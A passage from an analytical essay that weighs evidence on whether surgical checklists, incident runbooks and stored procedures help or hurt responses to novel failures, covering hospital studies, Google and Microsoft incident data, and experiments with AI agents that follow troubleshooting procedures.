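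The checklists may still have helped. If the fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in the later three months. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. Ontario's result is therefore incompatible with a benefit as large as the one in the WHO study, but consistent with a modest one.

South Carolina invited all its hospitals to join a twelve-step programme for introducing the checklist. According to Becker's ASC Review's *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths*, the 14 hospitals that took part performed about 40% of the state's inpatient surgery. Their death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the other hospitals rose. The organisers reported a 22% reduction in deaths, but this figure is relative to hospitals that did not take part, according to AJMC's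 *South Carolina Hospitals Saw Surgery Deaths Drop After Implementing WHO Checklist*. The participants' own death rate fell by 16%.

Scotland introduced the checklist nationally between 2008 and 2010. *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland* (2019), by Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and tests whether later figures depart from it. The data covered 6.8 million operations from 2000 to 2014. *Post-surgical deaths in Scotland fall by a third* (2019), a news report from the medical defence organisation MDDUS, gives the result as a 36.6% reduction in deaths, to 0.46 per 100 procedures, which implies a starting rate of about 0.73.

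| Hospitals | Death rate before | Death rate after | Change per 1,000 operations | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO study, 8 hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | −7 | −47% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | 0.71% | 0.65% | −0.6 | −8% |
| South Carolina, 14 participants | 3.38% | 2.84% | −5.4 | −16% |
| South Carolina, other hospitals | 3.5% | 3.71% | +2.1 | +6% |
| Scotland | about 0.73% | 0.46% | −2.7 | −37% |

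The death rates are not comparable between places. For example, the South Carolina figures cover only inpatients, while about 60% of the Ontario operations were day cases. The relative changes are easier to compare, but they still range from 8% to 47%.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that Ontario introduced its checklists badly. Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023), in *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*, describe a rapid rollout with little organised support and contrast it with the sustained effort in South Carolina. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals reported an educational programme or special effort. The hospitals that adopted checklists early were presumably keener, yet they did no better than the rest.

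Training may also help by itself. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, summarise an American study that partly separated the effects of training and checklists. Adverse events affected 23.6% of earlier patients, 15.9% of patients whose teams had only the training, and 8.2% of patients whose teams also used a checklist. The last group had only 73 patients, so 8.2% is about six people.

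Another explanation is that Ontario's hospitals already followed most of the checklist's steps. This fits the WHO study, in which poorer hospitals gained more. Ontario's large share of low-risk operations can't fully explain the small improvement, because the death rate among its inpatients was 1.71%, higher than in the WHO study before the checklist, and fell only to 1.58%. These inpatients may have received better care than the patients in the WHO study but been older or sicker. But South Carolina and Scotland, which also have well-equipped hospitals, reported much larger improvements.

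Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues studied the WHO surgical checklist at their own Chilean teaching hospital, where they had thought care was too good for a checklist to improve (*World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, 2016). They matched similar patients from before and after its introduction and found that the odds of death were 27% lower with the checklist. Wound infections did not fall, although they had fallen most in the WHO study. The data ran from 2005 to 2012, and many other things could have improved in that time.

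Any simple before-and-after comparison has the same problem, because it counts the effects of other changes as effects of the checklist. Haynes and colleagues argued that their study, at under a year, was too short for a general trend to produce such a large effect. But Qaiser and colleagues describe a later study of about 20,000 patients at Auckland City Hospital, one of the eight sites in the Haynes study, where outcomes had been improving since 2004, well before the hospital introduced the checklist.

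South Carolina's comparison group helps account for statewide trends, but hospitals that volunteer for a twelve-step programme and finish it may be improving for other reasons. Scotland's long data series helps account for trends that were already under way, but not for the several other changes made at the same time. The checklist was one part of a national patient safety programme, and Medical Xpress (2019) quotes a comment on the results that gives the checklist a key role but also credits other surgical safety measures.

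The favourable results also come from overlapping teams. Atul Gawande, who led the checklist's introduction, co-wrote both the WHO and Scottish studies, and Ariadne Labs, which he founded, helped to run and evaluate the South Carolina programme. The three results are therefore less independent than they appear, though this is no reason to dismiss them. Published studies may also favour the checklist because, as Urbach and colleagues point out, hospitals with disappointing results are less likely to publish them. In the review by Qaiser and colleagues, 12 of 13 studies reported fewer deaths after the checklist was introduced, but that count gives Ontario's uncertain 8% reduction the same weight as the WHO study's 47%.

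A randomised trial avoids many of these problems. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports a trial that introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so that some used it while others were still waiting. Complications followed 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% of those with it. Deaths also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the checklist can prevent complications when hospitals introduce it carefully, but its effect on deaths in ordinary use is much less certain.

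### Boxes ticked and steps done

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports on an editorial by Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, that accompanied the Ontario study. As the headline suggests, there is reason to doubt such figures, since the hospitals were reporting on themselves and knew the ministry would publish the results.

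Even in the WHO study, where the researchers trained the staff and each hospital had a full-time data collector, teams missed at least one of the six safety steps for 43% of patients after the hospitals adopted the checklist. A hospital can therefore use a checklist in every operation and still omit many of its steps.

Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory but fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a complete checklist, 16% higher for those with a partial one and 57% higher for those with none. Emergencies could explain some of this difference, because a team rushing to stop a haemorrhage is more likely to leave the form unfinished and its patient is more likely to die anyway. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains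 much of the apparent harm from incomplete checklists. It would also exaggerate the benefit of complete ones.

O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical checklists*, asked staff at an Irish hospital how they used a local version of the checklist. Audits had found that teams were generally applying it. The survey drew 107 replies. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses all most often answered "strongly disagree" when asked whether everyone stopped and listened during the checklist, and most often said that teams sometimes left sections incomplete. Yet most respondents believed that the checklist reduced errors. Anaesthetists complained that colleagues often went through it while the anaesthetist was busy securing the patient's airway.

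This was an opinion survey with a 43% response rate, so it can't establish how often teams skipped steps. It suggests that staff may approve of a procedure without following it closely. The form required signatures from a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse. Power thought this kind of record could become detached from the work.

Checklist use can also decline after the initial enthusiasm. O'Connor and colleagues cite a French hospital where it fell from 88% to 76% of operations in the first year. Staff may use checklists less partly because they did not write them and cannot easily change them. Turley and colleagues interviewed 51 surgical staff and administrators in five rich countries, and many used a version that their managers had imposed or that had gone unchanged for years. Hospitals often added items after an accident, much as Google's launch engineers do.

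Some teams had adapted the list thoughtfully. One British team moved the discussion of blood loss to a meeting before the operation, because matched blood could take an hour to obtain and it was too late to ask once the patient was unconscious. A New Zealand team removed a question about checking the anaesthetic machine because someone already had that job. Interviewees said changes like these made staff more willing to use the list, as Adler and Borys's account of enabling rules would predict. But most interviewees had volunteered or been suggested by colleagues, and the researchers did not compare patients' outcomes.

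O'Connor and colleagues warn that careless use of a checklist can create a false sense of security and make surgery less safe. For example, if a nurse ticks the box for antibiotics without checking, the surgeon may not ask about them, but might have asked if there were no checklist. The survey did not test whether this happened. The warning resembles the strong claim, but it concerns a failure the checklist was supposed to catch, whereas the strong claim is about harm that procedures cause in novel failures.

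Poor results are hard to interpret when teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the steps. If Ontario's teams mostly did this, the study provides little evidence about how well the checklist works when teams follow it, or about whether following it would have weakened their judgement. An AI company that reports a completed checklist for every launch has the same problem until someone checks, for a sample of launches, whether the listed work was done.

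### Documented processes and new inventions

Any effect of standardisation on how people in an organisation think might take years to appear. In *Process Management and Technological Innovation*, Benner and Tushman (2002) followed companies in the photography and paint industries over 20 years. They measured standardisation by counting certificates under ISO 9000, a set of international standards that require a company to document its processes and show auditors that it follows them.

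Benner and Tushman measured innovation with patents. Because a patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, they could estimate how much each new one relied on knowledge the company already used. Following March's distinction, they treated heavy reliance on familiar knowledge as exploitation and little or no reliance as exploration. In both industries, companies with more process management produced more exploitative patents, both in number and as a share of all their patents.

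Benner and Tushman concluded that exploitation crowds out exploration. A rising share of exploitative patents alone would not prove this. If a company goes from 50 exploitative and 50 exploratory patents a year to 80 and 50, the exploitative share rises from 50% to about 62%, although the company explores as much as before. Certification was also not random. If a company's managers had already decided to concentrate on existing products, that decision might have led it both to seek certification and to stop exploring.

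The link to novel failures is weaker still. A research department chooses its problems and may spend years on one, while an on-call engineer has to deal with whatever has broken, often within the hour. A paint company could stop exploring new chemistry and still quickly diagnose a strange fault in its factory, perhaps because its documented processes make the abnormal reading stand out, as Woods would expect. Conversely, a company full of inventive chemists may be slow to diagnose the fault if nobody there knows how the factory normally runs.

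The study still makes the strong claim more plausible, because it found a pattern in real companies consistent with March's simulation, over a period long enough for habits to change. If process management narrows what people look for in research, it might also narrow what they look for in an incident. To test that, researchers would have to follow certified and uncertified companies through faults their documents did not cover and measure how long each took to find the cause.

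### Emergencies that no item covers

The hospital studies also did not separate emergencies that the checklist addressed from those it did not. Haynes et al. and Urbach et al. counted all deaths and a fixed list of complications, and the main results from South Carolina and Scotland are overall death rates.

An overall death rate includes patients who die in unforeseen emergencies, so if the checklist lowers that rate, that is a good reason to use it. But, as with the break-even formula, the checklist can reduce deaths overall and still worsen outcomes in novel failures.

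Suppose one operation in 1,000 leads to an emergency the checklist doesn't cover, and 20% of those patients die. If the checklist made teams so much worse at improvising that 30% died, it would add one death per 10,000 operations, or about 11 in the later three months of the Ontario study. The confidence interval around Ontario's death rate for those months extended about 53 deaths in either direction, so an increase of that size would almost certainly have gone undetected.

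The WHO figures allow a rough check on how well hospitals treated patients who had complications. The number of deaths was equal to 13.6% of the number of patients with complications before the checklist and 11.4% afterwards. If the checklist had made staff less able to respond to complications, this percentage should have risen. It might have risen anyway, because the checklist prevented many wound infections, which are usually less deadly than complications such as cardiac arrest. The fall is therefore mildly reassuring, but it is small enough to be due to chance, and most of the complications were ones that surgeons see regularly.

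These studies measured early checklist use, which further limits what they show about Bainbridge's concern that skills fade over years. Haynes and colleagues began collecting their second set of data in the first week of checklist use, and the Ontario comparison ended six months after each hospital started using the checklist. The WHO checklist may also be a poor test of that concern, because a team that confirms 19 items still performs the whole operation itself.

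A better field study is feasible. If unlisted emergencies occurred once in 1,000 operations, researchers would need about 290 such emergencies with the checklist and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 20% to 30%. That would take roughly 580,000 operations, and the Scottish records cover more than ten times as many. Before comparing the outcomes, someone would have to read the case notes and decide, without knowing who survived, which emergencies the checklist had covered.

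## Studies of the engineers who run AI and software services

Large software companies log when each incident began, who worked on it and when it ended, so the effect of a runbook should be easier to measure than that of a surgical checklist. But the published figures come either from experience or from comparing incidents with and without a runbook, and they rarely treat novel failures separately.

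### Google's threefold improvement

The best-known figure comes from *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering. According to the chapter, working out best practices in advance and recording them in a playbook brings "roughly a 3x improvement in MTTR" over "winging it". The chapter gives no data or method and cites no study. Its author founded Google's reliability team and had presumably watched many incidents, but readers can't tell which ones he had in mind, or whether he counted any.

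The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the playbook. The chapter contrasts a heroic jack-of-all-trades with a practised engineer who has a playbook, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Google's engineers rehearse incidents in a role-playing exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. Writing a playbook also makes a team think about how its service could fail, which might help even if nobody used the playbook afterwards.

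The threefold figure probably describes incidents that had a playbook, and is unlikely to hold for all incidents together. The invented company in the earlier example spent 190 hours a year on incidents, 100 of them on novel ones. Even if playbooks ended every anticipated incident instantly, its MTTR would improve by a factor of only 1.9. A threefold improvement overall would require playbooks to shorten novel failures too, or novel failures to take up no more than a third of the hours. Google accepts that no playbook replaces engineers who can "think on the fly".

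The chapter also describes how engineers avoid launch reviews. In companies with separate development and operations teams, operations staff may add a launch check for every problem that has caused an outage. Developers then avoid the review by calling their launches "incremental updates" or by switching on a feature with a change of settings. As a result, an unusual change may reach users with less scrutiny than a shorter checklist would have given it. Procedures could contribute to novel failures in this way, but Google presents the behaviour as a familiar pattern and counts no cases.

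Google's own remedy is an error budget. A service with a target of 99.99% availability may be down for about 13 minutes a quarter, and developers can take risks with launches until they have used up those minutes. Downtime counts against the budget whether or not anyone foresaw its cause. But a chatbot may count as available even while it gives wrong answers.

### Troubleshooting guides at Microsoft

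Microsoft's researchers have also studied the guides its engineers use to handle incidents. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *How to Mitigate the Incident?*, examined 18 of the company's large online services and found that incidents could recur and that engineers could reuse the guides written for them. Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *AutoTSG*, reported that Microsoft had more than 50,000 guides and that over 60,000 engineers used them every month.

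Shetty and colleagues recorded which guides on-call engineers clicked on while handling incidents. Over four months, their data linked about 4,800 guides to incidents, which numbered 17,000 according to Microsoft's page on *AutoTSG*. Slightly more than half of those guides were used in only one incident. About 8% were used in at least ten, and one was used in 184. Engineers opened only 30 guides during outages, the most severe class of incident, compared with 1,893 during high-severity incidents. The researchers suggest that outages are rarer and may need deeper analysis. This fits the weak claim, but they do not give the number of outages, so it is unclear whether outages were less likely than other incidents to have a guide.

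Incidents in the top two severity classes, outages and high-severity incidents, lasted about 13 hours on average if an engineer opened a guide and about 19 hours otherwise. The paper claims that guides shortened outages, but its figures for outages alone are 36 hours with a guide and 2 without. The two numbers seem to be swapped. High-severity incidents without a guide averaged about 18 hours, so the average for both classes could reach 19 only if outages without a guide averaged more than 19.

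This comparison has the same weakness as the one by Chen and colleagues, because teams write guides for problems they already know. Suppose guides had no effect, and that ordinary incidents took 13 hours with or without one while novel incidents took 40. If just over a fifth of the incidents without a guide were novel, those incidents would average 19 hours, the figure Shetty and colleagues found. Guides probably save time, but we can't tell how much from these averages.

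A more recent estimate is higher. Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues (2026) report in *FixItFlow* that engineers at Microsoft resolved incidents 2.3 times faster when a guide was available. They don't give the average times or the number of incidents, and they don't make clear whether engineers wrote the guides or the researchers' own software generated them.

One software tool uses a language model to write guides from records of past incidents. It accepts only resolved incidents with at least six comments from engineers, and it must copy every command exactly from those comments. The guides can save engineers from writing down what the team already knows, but they are not designed to supply untried remedies. Of the 26 engineers who rated the guides, 61.5% gave them a good rating for clarity, 42.3% for factual accuracy and 23.1% for completeness.

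It is harder to establish how often a guide is missing or out of date. Unnikrishnan and colleagues say that some common problems lack guides, but give no figure. Shetty and colleagues analysed 428 comments that engineers had left on guides. Missing information was the main subject of 32% of the comments, broken links of 13%, incorrect content of 11%, empty guides of about 7% and outdated guides of 6.5%. These percentages do not show how many of Microsoft's guides had each problem, because they count comments, and people seldom comment on a guide that works. In a separate internal survey, engineers chose the quality and coverage of guides as the biggest of 19 possible problems with on-call work.

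Even popular guides have faults. For *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) chose 92 guides that nine teams had used often in recent months, and two people read each one line by line. Unclear instructions accounted for 37.4% of the faults. Typically the guide did not describe the action, or it set a condition that nobody could measure, such as high latency with no stated threshold. Another 27.2% were faults in database queries. The researchers wanted to know whether AI agents could carry out the guides, but they point out that most of the faults would trouble human readers too.

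### When the guide runs out

Mao and colleagues describe a guide for handling a fall in a service's availability, which shows how a good runbook can help with a novel failure. The engineer finds the most common error in the logs and compares it with a list of known errors. If it isn't there, she checks whether it comes from a file that somebody has just changed, and if so, rolls back the change. Otherwise, she checks whether availability has fallen in step with that of another service on which hers depends, and if so, passes the incident to that service's team. If none of these explanations fits, the last step is for an engineer to investigate further.

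After three checks that found nothing, an engineer facing a novel failure knows the error and has evidence against three common causes. If each check took ten minutes, she has also lost half an hour, unless she would have made the same checks anyway. Mao and colleagues found that about 46% of their guides contained steps that several people could do at once. Three engineers working in parallel could finish these checks in ten minutes.

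The guide also includes instructions on when to stop. Some of the other guides did not mark their end points, and one of the reviewers' categories was for steps after which nobody could tell what to do next. An engineer using such a guide may keep trying variations of a step when the problem is outside the guide's scope.

Researchers have learned less about these cases partly because of how they select incidents. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty, Bansal and Nath, examined severe incidents in Teams, Microsoft's chat and video-call service. According to Satarin's (2023) slides on the study, it covered 152 incidents, all with a complete postmortem. Chen and colleagues similarly chose severe generative-AI incidents whose records explained the cause in detail. Such records make the analysis possible, but requiring them excludes incidents that nobody managed to explain,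 which may include some of the most novel.

### An assistant that consults the runbook first

In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) followed eight on-call engineers at Amazon Web Services over 17 weeks and 232 tickets, which customers or alarms create when something needs attention. The engineers ran a data-reporting service that was not an AI product, but they worked with an AI assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The assistant was instructed to search the runbook before using any other tool. It posted its analysis on each new ticket after a median of 36 seconds, and the engineers decided what to do.

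After eight weeks, the researchers added another step. Once an engineer had resolved a ticket, the assistant compared the actual solution with the runbook and suggested improvements. The totals and averages below come from the paper's weekly figures.

| | First 8 weeks | Next 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets from automatic alarms | 68 | 135 |
| Average time to resolve them | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
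| Tickets from customers | 9 | 20 |
| Average time to resolve them | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |
| Runbook changes | 28 | 21 |
| Runbook changes per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |

D'Antonio and Xie report a downward trend in resolution times, but both averages were higher in the second period. Neither result means much, because the weekly average for alarm tickets varied between 0.67 and 12.91 days. In the first period, 11 tickets from a single week accounted for half the total time that alarm tickets stayed open. The assistant worked on every ticket from the first week, so there was no control group, and the paper gives no figures from before it arrived. A ticket may also stay open for reasons unrelated to diagnosis, and the researchers wished they had measured the time to diagnosis instead.

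The number of runbook changes per ticket fell by more than half after the assistant began suggesting them. Engineers had twice as many tickets by then, and D'Antonio and Xie note that engineers have less time to write in busier weeks. The runbook still grew by a third over the study, to about 82,000 words. It is unclear whether the new pages made it more useful.

The engineers liked the assistant and wanted to keep it. D'Antonio and Xie also observed that engineers given the same suggestions tended to reach similar solutions, and they consider this an advantage. It probably is for a recurring fault, but March's simulation suggests that it could be a disadvantage when the runbook is wrong and nobody is left to disagree with it.

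In a few incidents the cause was entirely new. In one, an internal software library misbehaved in a way that no document covered, and the assistant retrieved a loosely related runbook on dependency problems, which was little help. The on-call engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote a new runbook in case it happened again.

This is one of the few published cases in which an on-call engineer received a procedure that did not fit a novel failure. It supports the weak claim, but it would support the strong claim only if the irrelevant runbook had delayed the engineer, and the paper does not report how long the engineer spent on it. An engineer without the assistant might have searched the runbook by hand and found the same page. The on-call engineers also belonged to the team that developed the service, which gave them a good basis for intuition. Engineers who knew the service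 only through its runbook might have had much less, the situation Bainbridge feared.

D'Antonio and Xie expect such cases to become rarer as the runbook covers more situations. That depends on the engineers documenting failures faster than changes to the service create new ones.

### Rare faults with familiar symptoms

Unlike the Amazon team, which ran conventional software, the engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar and colleagues, 2022) ran machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data. The study predates the widespread use of chatbots, so it is better read as history than as a description of current practice. The engineers described many bugs that each appeared only once. One said that half the values in one kind of input data had been missing for a long time.

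These rare bugs still had similar symptoms, and engineers isolated them in similar ways. A runbook organised by symptom could therefore help when a list of known bugs would not.

Shankar and colleagues thought it would be difficult to sort the bugs into broader types. To decide which bugs matter, engineers need to know exactly when a model is performing badly, but feedback often arrives late. A lender, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower its model approved will repay. In the meantime, the engineers can judge the model's performance only if they have already found the bugs in its data and estimated the effect of each. Classifying bugs and measuring performance therefore depend on each other, and until engineers find a way around this, a company can't reliably say what share of its failures is novel.

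*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) is a later version of the study. Eight of the engineers interviewed said that reacting to a machine-learning bug usually took a long time, so they looked for ways to restore performance quickly. Mostly they added simple rules and filters around the model. For instance, a shop might filter out-of-stock products from its model's recommendations before anyone knows why the model started suggesting them.

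The filters accumulated until the system became what engineers call a "pipeline jungle". A quick fix can stop one novel failure but make the next harder to understand, because it adds another part that may interact with the rest. Perrow described this kind of problem. The interviews record only what engineers believed and remembered, so they can't establish how often filters caused later failures, or whether engineers with better runbooks would have added fewer filters.

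### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue sets in when engineers receive so many alerts that they stop giving each one proper attention. According to Shankar and Garcia, it typically affected engineers during on-call shifts of 7 or 14 days. Experienced engineers still preferred to look through the alerts and filter them personally rather than silence them or reduce their number.

One company tried to reduce alert fatigue with another model, which used how often engineers had acted on a given type of alert to determine whether to show them a new one. This should work well for familiar false alarms but could be dangerous in a novel failure, because an alert that engineers have rightly ignored 50 times may be the only sign of a new fault on the 51st. Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023) mention another approach, from a study of alerts at a large bank, in which an algorithm groups similar alerts and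 shows engineers a small set of distinct ones. An unusual alert would have a better chance of being shown under this approach, since it would resemble few others.

Google tries to limit on-call engineers to two events per shift of 8 to 12 hours, which leaves time to restore the service, investigate thoroughly and write a postmortem. It thinks engineers who handle more than that become too overwhelmed to learn from what happened.

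Adding alerts can use up this allowance quickly. If a service has 200 alerts, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm during a shift, the engineer will receive two false alarms per shift on average, which reaches the limit before anything has gone wrong. A company that adds an alert after every postmortem will gradually approach this point, even if each new alert seems reasonable by itself.

Alert fatigue is therefore a plausible way for monitoring to make the strong claim true, because alerts for anticipated failures could take up the attention that engineers need to notice a novel one. The evidence here consists of interviews and Google's rule of thumb, neither of which measures how many real failures tired engineers missed. The Amazon figures show no obvious pattern. The team resolved 20 alarm tickets in an average of less than a day one week and 26 tickets in an average of almost nine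 days the next, but the tickets varied in difficulty and nobody recorded how tired the engineers were. A company could investigate this with its own records by comparing how quickly engineers responded to genuine novel failures after quiet and noisy shifts.

### Automatic detection and human diagnosis

The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) examined 136 academic and industry sources and found that they often overlooked the difficulties practitioners face. Automated monitoring that a team could adapt to its own system was scarce. A second review by largely the same team, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), covered 94 sources and focused on systems in live use. In these sources, software did most of the observing, detection and reporting, while people still did much of the work of setting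 up monitors, investigating problems and responding to them.

Engineers therefore keep the part of the job that depends most on understanding the system, and the monitors often show them only part of it. The 2026 review divides an AI system into layers, from data preparation, through the model and the computers that run it, to the application where people use its output. AI agents have a further layer for planning and using tools. A fault can begin in one layer and appear in another, but no source in the review covered the entire system.

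An assistant that searches a company's documents before answering a question can give a wrong answer because the right document is missing, the search failed to find it, or the model misread it. A monitor that scores only the final answer can't distinguish between these causes. With an agent, it may also miss repeated loops or unsafe actions that led to a correct answer. Bajaj cites a study of agent systems in which no standard metric detected more than two of seven types of failure.

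Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in a live service. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where it comes largely from industry publications and vendors' claims. Offline tests also tend to favour anticipated failures, because researchers have to think of a fault before they can insert it to test a monitor.

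## Experiments with AI agents that follow written procedures

Tests of AI agents that respond to incidents also tend to favour anticipated failures. These tests matter because companies have begun to give runbooks to agents as well as engineers. An agent built by Mao and colleagues, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had a success rate of about 94% when carrying out Microsoft's troubleshooting guides. D'Antonio and Xie also had agents follow human-written procedures, to save engineers the work of gathering information.

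Agents are also convenient subjects because a researcher can delete an agent's procedures and present the same incident again, and the agent will not remember the first attempt.

### From matching a procedure to writing one

*Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks for the root cause of faults in online services, such as a slow checkout page. The agent compares a description of the fault with the titles of its stored procedures and picks the closest match, provided it meets a minimum similarity. It then turns the procedure into code and runs it from start to finish, because language models that take the steps one at a time tend to stray from the procedure in response to the latest result.

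The code might find that one service is losing data on the network. The main agent then looks for similar past incidents, a second agent suggests what type of fault this could be, and a third judges whether the root cause is clear. If it is, the main agent can report it. Otherwise the main agent repeats the loop with a more specific procedure, for example moving from general network checks to checks for a broken connection.

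If no stored procedure is similar enough, the agent writes a new one, using the existing procedures as examples. Pei and colleagues show one it wrote for an input/output error and describe it as imprecise but heading in the right direction. When first written, such a procedure is an untested guess, even though it has the same format as a tested one.

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks its playbooks first and investigates if none fits. It proposes a cause, works out what else would have to be true if that were the cause, and checks. It writes a new playbook only after the service has recovered, along with a small program to detect the same fault in future. On 11 open-source applications, this accumulated experience cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52%, including some that came back with different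 symptoms. The figure doesn't show how the playbooks affect the agent's first encounter with a new fault.

### Accuracy with and without procedures

Pei and colleagues tested their agent on a demonstration shop made up of more than ten services. They injected 90 faults of nine types, such as an overloaded processor, a shortage of memory or a delayed network connection. The agent had to name both the location and the type of each fault. It could give up to three answers, and each wrong answer lowered the score by 0.1, so one right answer and two wrong ones still scored 0.8.

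Running on GPT-4-Turbo, the agent averaged 64.0%. ReAct, a standard design in which the same model alternates between reasoning and acting without stored procedures, averaged 35.5%. With the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, the agent scored 54.1% and ReAct scored 19.2%.

The researchers then removed parts of the GPT-3.5 version. It scored 15.4% without the procedures and 27.5% with the procedures but without the instructions on how to use them, so having the documents was not enough. Removing any one of three helper agents also cut the score, to about 34% or 35%. The parts evidently depended on one another, and the version without procedures did slightly worse than ReAct, so its score is a poor guide to how an agent designed to work without procedures would do.

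These results are good evidence that procedures helped two early models with familiar types of fault. Pei and colleagues don't give a separate score for incidents that lacked a matching procedure, so the experiment doesn't test either the weak or the strong claim.

### A procedure that never opens the logs

Newer models may not need the same help. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Flow-of-Action from its published description and ran it on 90 incidents from eight public datasets. They compared it with four other published agents and three simple set-ups that left the investigation to the model. The first set-up gave the model all the evidence in a single request, the second let it query the data, and the third was Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent.

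The researchers used GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Averaged over these models, the simple set-ups ranked a correct cause first in 65% to 77% of incidents. The best published agent, Flow-of-Action, did so in 53%.

In one incident, a shop's cart service could not reach its inventory service. The cart's log, a running record of the software's activity, showed 609 refused connections during the incident, compared with 43 before it. A model that received all the evidence at once cited this increase and identified the inventory service as the cause. Flow-of-Action can choose only among the steps in its procedures, so it does not read the logs if the matching procedure has no step for doing so.

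This comes closest to being evidence for the strong claim in machines, because a procedure can keep an agent from evidence that it would otherwise have found, whereas an engineer with the same runbook could still open the log. But Bi and colleagues did not separate incidents that the procedures covered from those they didn't. The agents also differed in their tools and design, and on the 17 incidents with the fullest data, Flow-of-Action and Codex both scored 70.6%.

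Together, the two studies suggest that procedures mainly supplied knowledge that older models lacked, though the studies are too different to establish a trend. In 2025, Flow-of-Action beat the plain agent by 35 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 29 points with GPT-4-Turbo. In the 2026 test, which used models several generations newer, it trailed even the weakest simple set-up by 12 points. The simple set-ups reached 74% to 87% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the more powerful GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

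### Procedures first, other sources afterwards

An agent can consult procedures first and still use other sources. *SiriusHelper* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the Chinese technology company Tencent uses to support its data-processing platform. For specialised faults, the assistant searches 679 procedures first. If those don't help, it tries internal documents, then the web, and finally the model's general knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B plans the search, and DeepSeek V3.2 writes the answer.

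Tencent's on-call engineers picked 100 difficult support tickets and recorded the root cause of each. SiriusHelper gave the right answer for 73% of the tickets with its procedures and 63% after the researchers removed them. Without the procedures, it also searched more often (2.1 rounds per ticket instead of 1.3) and took about five seconds longer. Each version tried each ticket once, so the ten-ticket difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

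SiriusHelper also discards search results that don't fit the problem before reasoning about them. A simpler agent with the same ordered sources but no such filter scored 65%. This suggests that irrelevant documents can mislead an agent, although the filter applied to every kind of source, not just procedures.

The assistant writes new procedures from resolved tickets. It drafts each one three times and keeps it only if the drafts agree closely enough on the cause. It rejects tickets about intermittent faults, unresolved faults and faults that engineers only worked around. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude many of the cases that engineers understand least. Shen and colleagues did not report separate results for tickets that no procedure covered, and their test set was mostly frequent problems.

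Past incidents limit trained models much as they limit written procedures. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 68,000 security incidents. Their example is a software flaw discovered after the training data ends. The model can recommend only isolating the affected machine, a generic mitigation of the kind Mace describes. Once it can look up the flaw, it recommends a specific fix.

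### Routine commands and exceptions

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a University of Stuttgart dissertation, separates routine work from exceptions in its tests of agents that control a small laboratory production line. In each of 100 cases, the agents received a sequence of events and had to give the next command. Some cases followed standard operating procedures, while others involved exceptions such as a missing part, a failed sensor or an abnormal request. The overall scores imply 68 routine cases and 32 exceptions.

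Xia ran the cases before and after fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task.

| Model | Routine cases | Exceptions | Routine cases, fine-tuned | Exceptions, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 50% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 3% | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen2 7B | 63% | 69% | 97% | 97% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34% | 19% | 61% | 9% |

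Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never made a mistake in routine cases but got most exceptions wrong. People still rated its explanations for the exceptions an average of 4 out of 5 for plausibility. A supervisor who relied on the explanations might therefore have approved many wrong commands. But Xia counted a command as correct only if it matched a reference answer, and an unusual situation may have more than one reasonable response.

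Xia did not test the agents on the same exceptions without procedures, so GPT-4o's drop from 100% on routine cases to 41% on exceptions doesn't show that procedures made it worse at improvising. The exceptions may just have been harder. Qwen2 did slightly better on exceptions than on routine cases.

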